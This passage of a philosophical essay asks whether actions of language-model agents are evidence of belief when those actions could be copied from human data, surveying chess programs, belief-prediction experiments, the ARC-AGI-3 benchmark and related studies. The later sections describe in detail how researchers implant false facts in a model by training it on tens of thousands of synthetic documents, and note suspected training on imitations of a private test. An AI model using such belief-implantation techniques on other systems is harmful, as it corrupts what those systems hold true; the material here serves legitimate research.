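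Even when an agent's goal is known, its good performance in one setting can be compatible with quite different models of the world. Bellot and colleagues describe a medical AI that chooses between two treatments for patients whose blood pressure also affects the outcome. They construct two models of how the treatments work. In both, the first treatment gives a good result in 40 per cent of patients and the second in 60 per cent, and the pattern of blood pressures is the same. If the patients take another drug that fixes their blood pressure, the second treatment is better in one model, by 80 per cent to 20, and the first is better in the other, by 80 per cent to 40. Watching the AI treat ordinary patients, however many, would not reveal which model it had, or which treatment it would choose for patients on the other drug.

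Real agents are also less general than the theorem requires. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, prove that an imperfect agent that decides by looking only at the current state will fall short of any fixed guarantee of success on some long enough goal. They point out that agents often succeed with a completely wrong model of whatever doesn't affect their tasks. An agent that shops online may depend on a few crucial steps, such as logging in and submitting the order, without knowing what the rest of the site does. Lu and colleagues therefore test an agent one transition at a time. For the action with a probability of 0.7 and the same 101 subgoals, their limit on the error is about 0.03 instead of 0.07. However, their procedure checks the agent's choices against the true probability, so the tester must already know that probability.

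This piecemeal approach suits coding agents better than a claim about general agents does. An agent that reliably repairs date errors with different causes across many projects must contain information about how those causes produce the errors. Its success is much weaker evidence about anything its tasks never depended on.

### The same move from two chess programs

Two chess programs illustrate how the source of an action matters. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without any human games. Its neural network estimates the strength of a position and identifies promising moves, and the program searches through possible continuations before it moves. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, adapted the same kind of network to make Maia, which predicts what a human player would do. They trained nine versions, each on 12 million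 online games between players of similar strength. Maia plays the move it predicts a human would most likely play. It doesn't search ahead, because searching made its predictions 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate.

Maia's best version predicted the human move about 53 per cent of the time, while the best result for Leela, an open-source counterpart of AlphaZero, was 46 per cent. Yet the strongest Maia and the strongest Leela chose the same move in 63 per cent of positions. Suppose in one of these positions, Maia and AlphaZero both move a knight to a square where it attacks both the king and the queen. A person who did this would normally believe that the move wins the queen.

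Maia's move shows that people of a certain strength would probably play it. Their beliefs about the position explain why the move is common in the training games, and Maia plays it because it is common. Maia tends to blunder where people do, and it predicted their blunders better than the other programs did. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also trained it to estimate which player will win, but this estimate isn't used to choose the move. Maia could therefore estimate that a move loses and play it anyway. If the estimate had no influence on what Maia played, it would not count as a belief in the sense used here. However, both outputs come from one network and may depend on some of the same internal states.

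Maia does more than repeat games it has seen, and a program that imitates people can outperform them. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) reports that the version trained on players rated around 1100 had reached a rating of 1487 in fast games. This is probably because individual players make different mistakes, and a program that always plays the most popular move avoids the mistakes that few players make. A coding agent that is better than the programmers in its training data might have improved in the same way, without being rewarded for success.

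AlphaZero, by contrast, played the knight move because it searched the continuations and found that they scored well, and it had learned to score positions from the results of its own games. If a tester shifted one piece so that the opponent could safely capture the knight, the score would fall and AlphaZero would probably choose another move, even if most people would still play the knight move. Its choice depends on an assessment of where the move leads, combined with a preference for winning. This is much closer to belief than anything Maia's move reveals.

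The content of such a belief is less certain. A person who moves the knight has noticed that it attacks two pieces. Smith and colleagues point out that a program that relies on search may use a tactic repeatedly without any internal state that represents it, because the search finds each instance separately. AlphaZero's move is therefore evidence that it rates the resulting positions highly, but not that it represents the double attack as such. Its ability to look ahead also came partly from its designers, who gave it the rules of chess.

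An observer can't tell which kind of program is playing from the 63 per cent of positions in which the programs agree. To tell them apart, the observer needs positions where the popular move is bad. A coding agent has had both kinds of training, first on what people did and then on what worked. When it fixes an ordinary bug, the next step a typical programmer would take is usually also a good one, so both kinds of training favour it.

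## Whether the argument against action-based evidence succeeds for belief

An agent that finds no fault in the date routine and opens the settings file is doing what both copying and reward have taught it to do. A sceptic can turn this into an argument that the switch is no evidence of belief:

1. A marker supports the claim that an agent has a belief only if the marker is less likely without the belief than with it.
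2. Training on human action makes the marker just as likely without the belief.
3. Training on task success does not change this.
4. Therefore, the marker does not support the claim that a language-model agent has the belief.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion must reject at least one premise. Andrews and Birch's argument and Schwitzgebel and Pober's are about feeling and consciousness rather than belief, so someone could accept those arguments and reject this one.

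### The charge of a double standard

The first premise expresses the point that a marker with a likelihood ratio of 1 is no evidence. This is hard to deny, though people defending inferences from behaviour can easily forget it.

In *Beyond Computational Functionalism*, Palminteri and Wu defend inferring mental states from behaviour. Their behavioural inference principle allows an observer to attribute consciousness to a system if doing so helps to explain and predict what the system does, and they extend it to other mental processes. People infer each other's consciousness from behaviour because they cannot observe it directly, so Palminteri and Wu think it is a double standard to require that a machine also carry out particular internal computations. They do not use the principle to argue that language models are already conscious, and they think current models probably are not, at least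 in the richer sense.

They write the inference as

$$P(Z \mid X) \propto P(X \mid Z)\,P(Z),$$

where $Z$ is the mental process and $X$ the behaviour. On their account, people react differently to the same behaviour in an animal and in a machine because they give the machine a lower prior probability, $P(Z)$. The machine therefore needs more evidence, but evidence of the same kind.

The formula is correct, but writing it as a proportionality leaves out the probability of the behaviour without the process, which is where the gaming problem arises. Suppose an observer starts with a probability of 0.02 that a machine has some belief. Three independent markers, each with a likelihood ratio of 9, would raise it to about 0.94, so a low prior is not a serious obstacle. But if the machine could have learned the markers from human data, their ratios might be close to 1, and the three together would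 hardly change the probability.

*Perfect AI Mimicry and the Epistemology of Consciousness* (2025) makes a similar charge of inconsistency. It imagines a machine that nobody can distinguish from a person by interacting with it, and argues that anyone who treats the two differently must be relying on something outside the interaction, which it takes to be metaphysical commitments. Training history is also outside the interaction, but it isn't metaphysical. If two pupils hand in the same perfect answers and their teacher learns that one had seen the answer sheet, the teacher will draw different conclusions about what each pupil knows. This isn't a double standard, because the teacher would have reasoned the same way if the other pupil had seen the sheet. However, having seen the sheet doesn't show that the pupil is ignorant.

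### Whether belief leaves room for gaming

The sceptic assumes that an agent could act as a believer would without having the belief. Interpretationists, of whom Dennett is the best known, hold a view that seems to rule this out. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) quotes a recent version by the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, on which a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. On this view, if all of an agent's actions could be predicted this way, the agent would have the beliefs and so could not be gaming them.

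However, an observer sees only some of an agent's actions. The agent that learned from engineers who already knew the fault's location appears to know it too if it happens to open the right file, but it would also edit a file with no fault. For an interpretationist, gaming a marker means showing it in the test without the wider pattern of action it normally indicates. The sceptic's second premise is then a claim about how the agent behaves in other situations, and more tests could settle it without anyone looking inside the agent.

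Other philosophers think that belief requires more than a pattern of action. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for an internal representation to count as belief-like. Roughly, it should usually be right about things the model is in a position to know (accuracy), fit together logically with the model's other representations (coherence), work the same way across subjects (uniformity), and influence what the model does (use). *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein) also examines internal representations and dispositions to act separately. The definition of belief used here is closer to these views than to interpretationism, because it requires a state that guides action. It allows two agents to do the same things when only one has the belief.

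The two sides should disagree about Block's lookup-table machine. Suppose its table covers debugging, and the machine opens the settings file after finding nothing wrong in the date routine. It would also write a sensible memo blaming the settings if that were its task. An interpretationist who cares only about prediction should say that the machine believes the fault is in the settings. Someone who requires an inner representation should deny it, because the machine has no single state that represents the fault and guides both actions. The command to open the file and the memo come from separate entries in the table, and changing one would not change the other.

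Palminteri and Wu answer that such a lookup table is physically impossible. They argue that it would need infinite memory and take infinitely long to find a response, so a scientist waiting for one could reject it based on its behaviour alone. This overstates the case, because a table for conversations of limited length would be finite, though still far too large to build. Their answer works against the table but not against a program that predicts what people do, because developers already build such programs. Maia, for example, plays plausible human chess without storing every position.

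Evidence of belief is still harder to game than evidence of consciousness. A system that feels nothing could produce a perfectly worded plea not to be turned off. But a belief is partly defined by what it does, so a system that could imitate this on unfamiliar problems would probably have most of what the definition requires, as the case of the strict examiner suggested. Gaming is a much more plausible explanation when a test covers only a few actions that are common in the training data.

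### Predicting a model's decisions from one belief

Smolin and Wilder ran roughly the test an interpretationist would want. They gave nine language models 500 cases in each of three domains. In the medical domain, a model read a patient's profile from an American health survey and considered whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf, and considered whether a particular player was one. In the third, it read about a social-science experiment and considered which of two conditions would produce the higher average result.

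Each model answered 16 prompts about every case. Three asked for a probability, such as the chance that the patient had the disease, given as a number, on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", or as a choice between five ranges. The other 13 asked for a decision. One simply asked whether to screen the patient, and the other 12 described the stakes in different ways. A model might be told to screen anyone with at least a 10 per cent chance of disease, that missing a sick patient was nine times as bad as screening a healthy one, or that a bet would gain nine points if the patient was ill and lose one if not. For someone who wants the best average result, all three imply a threshold of 10 per cent. Other prompts used thresholds of 5, 20 and 33.3 per cent. A model that gives a patient a 15 per cent chance of disease should therefore answer yes when the threshold is 5 or 10 per cent and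 no when it is 20 or 33.3 per cent.

Smolin and Wilder then supposed that a single hidden number $z$, between 0 and 1, lay behind all 16 answers. This number was the model's degree of belief. A single number can encode any set of answers if the code is complicated enough, so they allowed only simple relationships between $z$ and the answers. For a yes-or-no decision $j$, the relationship was

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{yes}_j)}{1 - P(\text{yes}_j)} = \alpha_j + \beta_j \ln\frac{z}{1 - z}, \qquad \beta_j > 0.$$

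The condition on $\beta_j$ means that a stronger belief always makes a yes more likely. A large $\beta_j$ means that the model switches sharply from no to yes at some value of $z$, and $\alpha_j$ helps determine that value. Smolin and Wilder estimated these quantities from most of the cases and kept about 100 in each domain for testing. In the test cases, they inferred $z$ from a model's three judgements of likelihood and used it to predict the 13 decisions, or did the reverse.

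The predictions for the most capable models were good. When two cases received different answers, the predictions put them in the right order 80 to 95 per cent of the time (a concordance of 0.8 to 0.95), compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The predictions also accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the answers. Both figures were much lower for the less capable models, and accuracy broadly rose with general capability.

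Other results suggest that capable models do not have a separate habit for each kind of question. Predictions for these models remained accurate when Smolin and Wilder fitted the relationships in two domains and tested them in the third, and when they fitted them on two ways of describing the stakes and tested them on the third. Allowing a second hidden number did not noticeably improve the predictions. Weaker models often needed a stronger belief to accept a bet than to follow an equivalent rule, but this difference had largely disappeared in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models compared in detail.

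Smolin and Wilder nevertheless grant that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs. They tested only whether attributing a belief helps predict a model's answers, and left open how the model produces those answers. A model might estimate the patient's risk and decide accordingly, or it might predict how a sensible doctor would answer each question. A sensible doctor's answers would all follow from one estimate, so a good imitation of them would fit the formula equally well. For the same reason, the improvement with capability could mean that stronger models have more coherent beliefs, or that they are better at imitating people who have coherent beliefs.

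Another of their experiments does not separate these possibilities either. Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reasoned about each of 30 cases five times, and the researchers asked for a probability five times after each passage of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a case depended on which passage came before. The models were therefore not just repeating a fixed view of what a typical person would say about the case. But a program that imitates a doctor would also be influenced by what the doctor had apparently just written.

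An interpretationist can reply that a model whose answers are this predictable has the belief, whatever produces them. To meet Herrmann and Levinstein's stricter criterion of use, someone would have to find a state inside the model that corresponds to $z$ and show that it influences the decisions. In either case, the decisions were answers to single questions. Smolin and Wilder leave to future work whether beliefs predict behaviour equally well in other tasks, which would include an agent's search through a project.

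### Copied performance and copied capacity

The second premise is plausible if training on human action teaches an agent only to reproduce what believers did. It fails if training gives the agent the ability that made believers act that way. An agent that can form beliefs about faults would open the settings file less often when it did not believe the fault was there.

Alex, an African grey parrot, shows that copying can produce a capacity. The psychologist Irene Pepperberg taught him words largely by letting him watch one person teach another. His teachers had beliefs, and Schwitzgebel and Pober say that he used the same abilities that parrots use for mimicry. But they count his words as genuine signals because he said "four corner paper" when square pieces of paper were present. By contrast, a parrot that says "Polly wants a cracker" to please its owner may say it whether or not it is hungry.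 The child who repeats "blicket" is like Alex if she can then pick out another blicket that nobody has named for her.

A performer can also have beliefs that the performance does not express. Schwitzgebel and Pober mention a child who grabs a pretend briefcase and announces she will be late for work. She is copying an adult and does not believe she has a job, but she has many other beliefs, including some about briefcases. Even if an observer could prove that an agent's search was only a performance, the agent might still have beliefs about other things.

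Imitation sometimes changes more than the behaviour in the examples. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) compares models trained on reactions that fit either a negative or a positive belief about competence, personal worth or connection with others. In five training runs on three small models, training on reactions that fit the negative belief about competence led to "I don't know" answers 7 to 16 percentage points more often than training on those that fit the positive one. This difference was larger than the corresponding one for worth or connection in every run, as we would expect if the training had changed something specific to competence.

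The title attributes such changes to beliefs, but a more cautious explanation is imitation. People who belittle their own successes probably also admit ignorance more often, and the models could have learned from earlier text that these habits go together. Training on the reactions would then have led the models to imitate such people more broadly. The experiment is good evidence that imitation can spread beyond the actions used in training, but weaker evidence that beliefs caused the changes.

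In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) first defend the view that a language model is a cultural technology like a photocopier, which passes on what people have written. On this view, even a new sentence could get its meaning from the human text the model learned from. The view is harder to maintain when a model introduces a new name for a new thing, because no human text connects the two. Coding agents do this whenever they create a file, name it and refer to it later. Records of human work can teach an agent how to use such names, but not what this particular name refers to. The agent has to get that from its own trajectory, so it must have learned something more general than a sequence of actions.

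An agent's training explains how it came to search for bugs but leaves open what guides it through a particular project, so the training explanation does not by itself make a belief unnecessary. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) describes the contrary view, that training already explains the search and no belief is needed, as an argument from superfluity. According to the paper, this argument works only if the two explanations cannot both be true and the one without mental states is informative enough to be preferred. For comparison, an engineer's education explains why she searches methodically, but it does not make her belief about the settings unnecessary, because that belief explains why she opens a particular file today.

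The second premise is therefore true of some markers and false of others. Programmers often switch to another file after finding nothing wrong in the first, so an agent could easily have learned the switch as a sequence. An agent is less likely to have learned an action that depends on a fact found only in the current project. Even for the switch, the premise as stated is too strong unless an agent without the belief is certain to game that marker.

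### When success depends on using the evidence

According to the third premise, training on task success leaves the problem unchanged. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, give a philosophical reason to think otherwise. They argue that a state is a belief partly because truth is its standard of correctness. A person who is not the head chef at a French restaurant makes a mistake if she believes she is, but not if she only imagines it. The states inside a model that has only learned to predict text can represent the world, but their only standard is how well they help the model predict. A false but simple picture of the world would meet that standard better than a true one if it predicted the text better. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that such states are not beliefs, but that they can become beliefs if developers go on to reward the model for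 being truthful.

It is unclear whether this applies to agents. A checker that runs a repaired program rewards repairs, and a true representation of the fault is useful only if it leads to a repair. Human beliefs may be similar, since natural selection rewarded survival rather than truth. In any case, the definition of belief used here does not mention a standard of correctness, so the premise depends on whether success makes the marker less likely to appear without the belief.

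It sometimes does. Suppose an agent opens several files in every attempt but uses what it finds in only 50 per cent of them, and in the rest edits the settings regardless of what the files contain. With the success rates from the earlier example, ten rounds of training on its successes would raise the share of attempts in which it uses what it finds to about 95 per cent. An observer who sees the agent open files would then have a much better reason to think that their contents will affect what it does.

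This result depends on one kind of attempt succeeding more often than the other. If the fault were always in the settings, both would succeed equally often and the training would favour neither. Reward can also produce a habit that responds to evidence, so using what is in the files does not by itself prove belief. But the third premise, that success never helps, is false where an agent could not have succeeded without information about the fault. The theorem about world models supports the same point for agents that succeed at a wide enough range of goals.

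### Whether a cluster of markers is more reliable

An observer who doubts a single marker could look for several. Palminteri and Wu think that no single test will ever establish consciousness and that evidence will have to accumulate. They compare researchers to the blind monks in the parable, who each touch a different part of an elephant and mistake it for a snake, a fan or a tree. The monks could have identified the elephant by combining their findings.

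Mikeda (2026), in *When Should We Protect AI?*, applies this idea to gaming. She credits Andrews with the point that a system might game single markers, but a cluster of markers from independent sources keeps its value. Her own framework for judging whether an AI system is conscious uses evidence from five areas, including agency and awareness of one's own thinking, because a system that mimics one will not automatically look convincing in all five. She does not claim that this fully solves the problem, and she also asks for evidence about how the system is built.

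Several markers are much stronger evidence if they are independent. Five independent markers, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, have a combined ratio of $2^5 = 32$, which raises an observer's probability from 0.2 to about 0.89. If all five come from one copied pattern, so that an agent that shows one shows the rest, the last four add nothing. The combined ratio is then 2, and the probability rises only to about 0.33.

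The markers of belief are especially likely to come from a single learned pattern. Someone who believes that the fault is in the settings file will open it, read it closely, edit it, run the tests and mention the settings in the report. These actions occur together in the training data because people do them together. An agent that has learned to imitate such people will also have learned how the actions are connected, so a good imitation would produce a convincing cluster of them.

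Partial dependence is enough to limit what a cluster can show. Let $g$ now be the probability that an agent without the belief games the whole cluster, and suppose that such an agent shows the cluster $C$ as often as a believer does. Then

$$P(C \mid \neg B) \ge g\,P(C \mid B), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{P(C \mid B)}{P(C \mid \neg B)} \le \frac{1}{g}.$$

Even with a hundred markers, the ratio cannot exceed 10 if $g$ is 0.1, or 2 if $g$ is 0.5. Five markers can be enough to bring it close to the limit. Suppose a believer shows each marker with probability 0.8, and an agent that neither has the belief nor games the cluster shows each with probability 0.4. With $g$ at 0.5, the combined ratio for five markers is about 1.94.

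Adding markers therefore helps only up to a point, after which the observer has to reduce $g$. The chimpanzee experiments did this by varying the test, so that a simple habit that could explain one result could not explain them all.

The same limit applies to a proposal in *On Birch's "AI Consciousness"*, a blog post that gives several reasons why researchers might overcome the gaming problem. One is that they could ask many variants of a model whether they are conscious. Reports that stay the same across the variants would be more credible than reports that differ. This could expose an answer that one round of fine-tuning happened to produce. But if all the variants learned from the same human text, their agreement could also come from that text. Shared training text could likewise explain why five coding agents all switch to the settings file.

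Another of Mikeda's suggestions fits the mathematics better. She gives more weight to signs of consciousness when a system's developers did not design it to produce them. She compares Replika, a companion app designed for emotional relationships, with OpenClaw, an agent that carries out tasks on a user's computer. This should lower $g$ where the developers' choices are the main worry. It lowers $g$ less for a coding agent, which may have learned how believers search from ordinary records of programmers at work, without any developer wanting it to look like a believer.

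### What survives of the argument

The sceptic's argument does not show that language-model agents lack beliefs. That conclusion would require the claim that nothing with their training history could have beliefs, which *Deflating Deflationism* calls an argument from exclusion. Some philosophers think that whether something has a mind depends on its history. Davidson imagined Swampman, a molecule-for-molecule copy of himself created by chance, and on some theories Swampman has no mind because he has the wrong origin. These theories are controversial, and someone who accepted one would still have to show that training is also the wrong kind of origin. Schwitzgebel and Pober treat an entity's history only as evidence about what explains its behaviour, so they do not rely on these theories.

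*On Birch's "AI Consciousness"* adds that it would be a fallacy to conclude that chatbots aren't conscious just because people attribute consciousness to them for bad reasons. The same holds for belief. An observer who learns that the agent would have switched files anyway should return to their initial probability, not go below it.

The argument also fails to show that actions can never be evidence of belief in these agents, because its second premise does not hold for every marker and its third fails when success depends on information about the fault. But it succeeds against many markers that observers are most likely to notice. If an action is common in human records, and training on success would not have eliminated agents that perform it without the belief, then seeing the action is little or no reason to attribute the belief. The switch from the date routine to the settings is an example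 when nothing else is known about the agent. It would be better evidence if an observer could establish that the agent could not have learned the switch from anyone.

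## Controls on what the agent could have learned by copying

A chimpanzee's keepers know roughly what it has had the chance to learn, but nobody has read the trillions of tokens used to train a language-model agent. Researchers who want to rule out copying therefore have to set up controls. They can keep some text out of training, give the agent a problem that nobody has solved in writing, teach it a falsehood that nobody believes, or train an agent without human demonstrations.

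### Keeping text out of training

The philosopher Susan Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner proposed a test for machine consciousness that controls for copying. In Scientific American's *Is Anyone Home?*, they suggest that people easily grasp ideas such as ghosts, reincarnation and swapping bodies because they know from the inside what it is like to be conscious. Their test begins by asking a machine whether it thinks of itself as anything more than its physical self. It then uses stories about swapped bodies and philosophical questions about consciousness, and at its hardest it checks whether the machine comes up with such ideas by itself. A machine that had read about ghosts could discuss them without any experience of its own, so Schneider and Turner would first "box in" the machine, cutting it off from the internet and from knowledge of the world, especially of consciousness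 and neuroscience. They regard passing as sufficient evidence of consciousness but not as necessary, since an infant would fail.

The box is aimed at the sceptic's second premise, that training on human data makes a marker just as likely without the underlying state. A machine that has never come across human talk of the mind can't have copied it. But Schneider and Turner thought the machine would need to be in the box only during the test. Boxing a current language model then is too late, because it has already learned from many discussions of ghosts and souls. Birch therefore thinks the test fails for such models. Developers would have to train a new model on text without these discussions, and a sceptic could still reply that people's inner lives show in almost everything they write.

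Nautilus' *This Test for Machine Consciousness Has an Audience Problem* raises a different objection, that the test can persuade only people who distrust fluent talk about souls from a machine that has read about them but would trust the same talk from a machine that had not. It is unclear who holds this intermediate view. The audience is easier to find when the test is for belief. A change in training ought to persuade anyone who attributes beliefs to chimpanzees because of what they do and doubts language-model agents only because of how they were trained.

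Filtering is harder for belief than for consciousness. A filter can look for words like "soul" and "consciousness", but records of people acting on their beliefs seldom mention belief. Deleting every sentence that contains "believe" or "think" would still leave the history of a programmer who opened one file and then another. Removing all such histories would remove most of what people have written about doing anything. A more realistic option is to remove one kind of activity, such as debugging, and the simplest way to do this thoroughly is to use only text older than the activity.

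In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) describe training a model with 7.24 billion parameters on 54 billion tokens of text from before 1913. Teaching such a model to follow instructions could easily reintroduce modern text, so they limited the responses used in this stage to vocabulary from the historical documents. They also built a test with 2,344 historical events to check how much the model knows about its own period and whether it knows about anything later. Talkie, the subject of *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1930. Its developers used conventional software to turn scanned pages into text, because newer AI systems can insert modern facts into old documents. These precautions are necessary because telling an ordinary model to behave as if it were 1913 does not reliably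 remove what it knows about later events.

These projects are about history, forecasting and human behaviour, but their models could also be used to test for belief. Suppose someone took a model trained only on text from before 1913, taught it a few commands for opening and changing files without showing it any searches, and then gave it a simple program with a fault in the settings. If the agent found nothing wrong in one file and opened another, it could not have copied this from a programmer, though it could have copied the habit of looking in one place after another from a plumber looking for a leak or a detective looking for a letter. It would still have to recognise that a file without a fault is like an empty drawer. Copying the capacity to search would be no reason to deny that the agent has beliefs, just as the parrot Alex learned words by watching people teach each other.

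Families of models with successive training cutoffs allow a more modest comparison. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists several, including TiMaGPT (twelve models with cutoffs between 2011 and 2022) and ChronoGPT (one model for each year from 1999 to 2024). Their developers wanted forecasting models that could not have read about the future. With more capable models of this kind, an observer could compare two that differ mainly in whether their training text predates a particular repair. If only the newer model goes straight to the faulty file, it probably remembers the repair. If both find the fault after a similar search, memory of that repair does not explain the search. This comparison would be cleaner than disguising a project's names, because disguised names can also make the code harder to read.

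### Games with hidden rules

An agent can't copy a solution that nobody has recorded. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests how well AI systems handle new problems, has built a large collection of problems with no recorded solutions. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes small video games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured squares and can press a few keys or an undo button and, in some games, click on a square. At launch, language models were told how to reply, but little more about the game itself than that it was a game and the aim was to win.

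The designers tried to remove familiar cues by leaving out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". The games have no recognisable keys, so an agent could not collect a useless one out of habit, as the maze agent may have done. The designers also checked that the games differ from one another. Two games are probably too similar if a single program can solve both and is less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. The 110 private games deliberately use different rules from the 25 public ones, which are for demonstration. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept only games that at least two of them completed on first sight.

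A player can sometimes win by luck or persistence, so the designers also limited the value of both. They required that a player who chooses actions at random should solve a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts, apart from the introductory levels. The score for each completed level is

$$S = \min\left(1.15, \frac{h}{a}\right)^2,$$

where $a$ is the number of actions the agent took and $h$ the number a reasonably good human needed. An agent that takes 20 actions where the human took 10 gets 25 per cent, and one that takes 100 gets 1 per cent. Later levels, which combine rules from earlier ones, count for more. An earlier preview was kinder to blind search. According to *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025), it ranked agents by the number of levels they completed, used actions only to break ties, and allowed up to 96,000 of them in a single game.

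When the final version appeared in March 2026, the best leading model scored 0.5 per cent. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports much higher scores from September for OpenAI's newest model, all on a private set. These scores depend on the harness, the code that connects the model to the game. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* distinguishes a Standard harness, which carries forward the notes the model chooses to keep, from a Provider Adapter, which also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long histories. The two other results in the table come from The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

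| Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, at launch | None beyond the basic prompt | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, with reasoning switched off | Provider Adapter | 96.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

The Standard results are the right ones for comparing models from different companies, but the effect of the harness also matters to someone looking for beliefs. Astra did far better when it kept its earlier reasoning but did no new reasoning before each move than when it reasoned as much as possible but kept only its own notes. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game where no leading model had got past the first level, Sol completed all six levels once it could keep its reasoning. We would expect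 this if success depends on a lasting representation of the game's rules. In that case, the system that has the representation is the model together with its harness, which is also the system that acts.

An agent that succeeds at ARC-AGI-3 therefore can't have copied particular solutions, apart from a small risk that a private game has leaked. It could still have copied ways to explore. People have written a great deal about how to work out an unfamiliar game, and an agent could have learned from them to press each key once and watch what moves. But it could not have learned from them which key rotates the red shape in this game. An agent that finds this out on the second level and uses it efficiently on the fifth must have retained it somehow. Because random play is so unlikely to succeed, an efficient solution has a high likelihood ratio as a marker that something in the agent represents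 the rule.

A more serious problem is that developers can train an agent on imitations of the test. They can have a model generate millions of similar games, solve them, check the solutions and learn from the successful attempts. An agent trained this way might recognise a private game as a variant of one it already knows. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, its earlier collections of puzzles. When it tested Google's Gemini 3, the prompt gave the puzzles' colours only as numbers and did not name the test, yet the model's reasoning used the right colour for each number. The foundation can keep its games private, but it can't inspect all of a company's training data. Designers can also build their own knowledge of the games into a harness. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0 per cent without a harness and 97.1 per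 cent with one that researchers had written after studying some of the public games. In another game, it scored 0 per cent with or without the harness.

The same caution applies to entries in ARC Prize's competition, because their designers build them specifically for it. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports a score of 16.53 on hidden games for a system that ran offline for at most nine hours on one graphics processor. Some of that success may be due to the designers. But an agent prepared for many possible rules still has to work out which of them apply to the game it is playing, so preparation weakens the evidence without removing it.

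According to ARC Prize, Astra wrote down the mechanics of games as logical rules and developed its own shorthand for them. Such a note could be the belief itself, if it guides the later moves, or a commentary on moves the model would have made anyway. We can't tell which from the score. The score also rewards only agents that are right about the rules, so it is little evidence of what an agent does with a mistaken belief.

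### Acting on a fact that nobody believes

Mistaken beliefs are useful in experiments because the actual facts don't explain the actions that follow from them. If a person drives to a shop that closed last year, the best explanation is that she thinks it is still open. Researchers can similarly implant a false belief in a language model. This is another way to challenge the second premise, because if nobody holds the implanted belief, the human data contain no actions based on it for the model to copy.

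Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, did this with synthetic documents. For each false fact, they wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which the fact is true, including its background and consequences. A language model turned this description into tens of thousands of documents, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. They mixed 40,000 of these with as many ordinary web pages and trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to predict the text. The web pages helped keep the model from bringing up the false fact in unrelated conversations.

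They implanted 24 facts, usually one at a time. Some were plausible news, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries. Others were technical mistakes, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane, or obvious errors, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance instead of the square.

One of their tests checked whether models would act on a false fact. A model that had learned that cakes bake at 450°F, rather than the usual 350°F, had to write code for a smart oven or build a web page with a recipe. It had tools for the task and was not asked what it believed about cakes. Another language model then judged whether the result fitted the false fact or the true one, and the researchers left out unclear cases. The trained models mostly acted on the false facts, except for the most obviously false ones. The facts also affected answers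 to less direct questions, such as how much a bakery should budget for oven maintenance, which depends on how hot the ovens run.

For plausible recent events, the comparison with the original model is weak because the original model often favored the false version too. The real events had been surprising, so a model with no information about them tended to treat them as not having happened. For technical facts that a model would otherwise get right, a change in its actions is much better evidence that the documents had an effect.

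Models trained on documents asserting a false fact acted on it, but so did models that were merely given the fact in a prompt, which the researchers chose as the most convincing of 20 versions. The researchers put both groups under pressure, either by telling them that they had just been trained on something false and should answer according to what they really believed, or by having another model argue against the fact over four turns. Models with the fact in the prompt often abandoned it, while those trained on documents usually kept it unless it was obviously false. A model that sets an oven to 450°F may therefore have absorbed the false fact, or it may be going along with its instructions.

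Sticking to a claim under pressure is not always good evidence of belief either. The chimpanzees were convincing because they changed their minds when they lost their reason for a choice, whereas some of the trained models argued back when another model pointed out contradictions. This may have been reasonable, since they had learned from 40,000 documents that supported the claim. It is harder to reconcile a single belief with the results from the model trained on a false law of gravity, which used the law to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to find the error in a text. People can be inconsistent in this way too, but the state that guided the model's calculations did not guide its criticism, so an observer should not assume that it would influence every relevant action.

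The sceptic's main objection is that the model could have copied its actions from the documents used to implant the belief. A textbook from a world in which cakes bake at 450°F would contain recipes, and an article about bakeries might describe a baker setting her oven. A model trained on thousands of such documents could follow their examples when it writes oven code. Slocum and colleagues found that the implanted fact spread much further when the documents were varied than when they paraphrased a single description. That could be because variety helps a model form a general belief, but more varied documents also describe more of the things that believers do.

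Comparing the trained model with the original can't rule out copying. Suppose the original model sets the oven to 450°F in 5 per cent of attempts and the trained model does so in 90 per cent. This gives a ratio of 18 in favour of the training having had an effect. The likelihood ratio for belief instead compares the trained model with one that learned from the same documents, but only to copy what they describe. If that model would choose 450°F in 80 per cent of attempts, the ratio is only 1.125.

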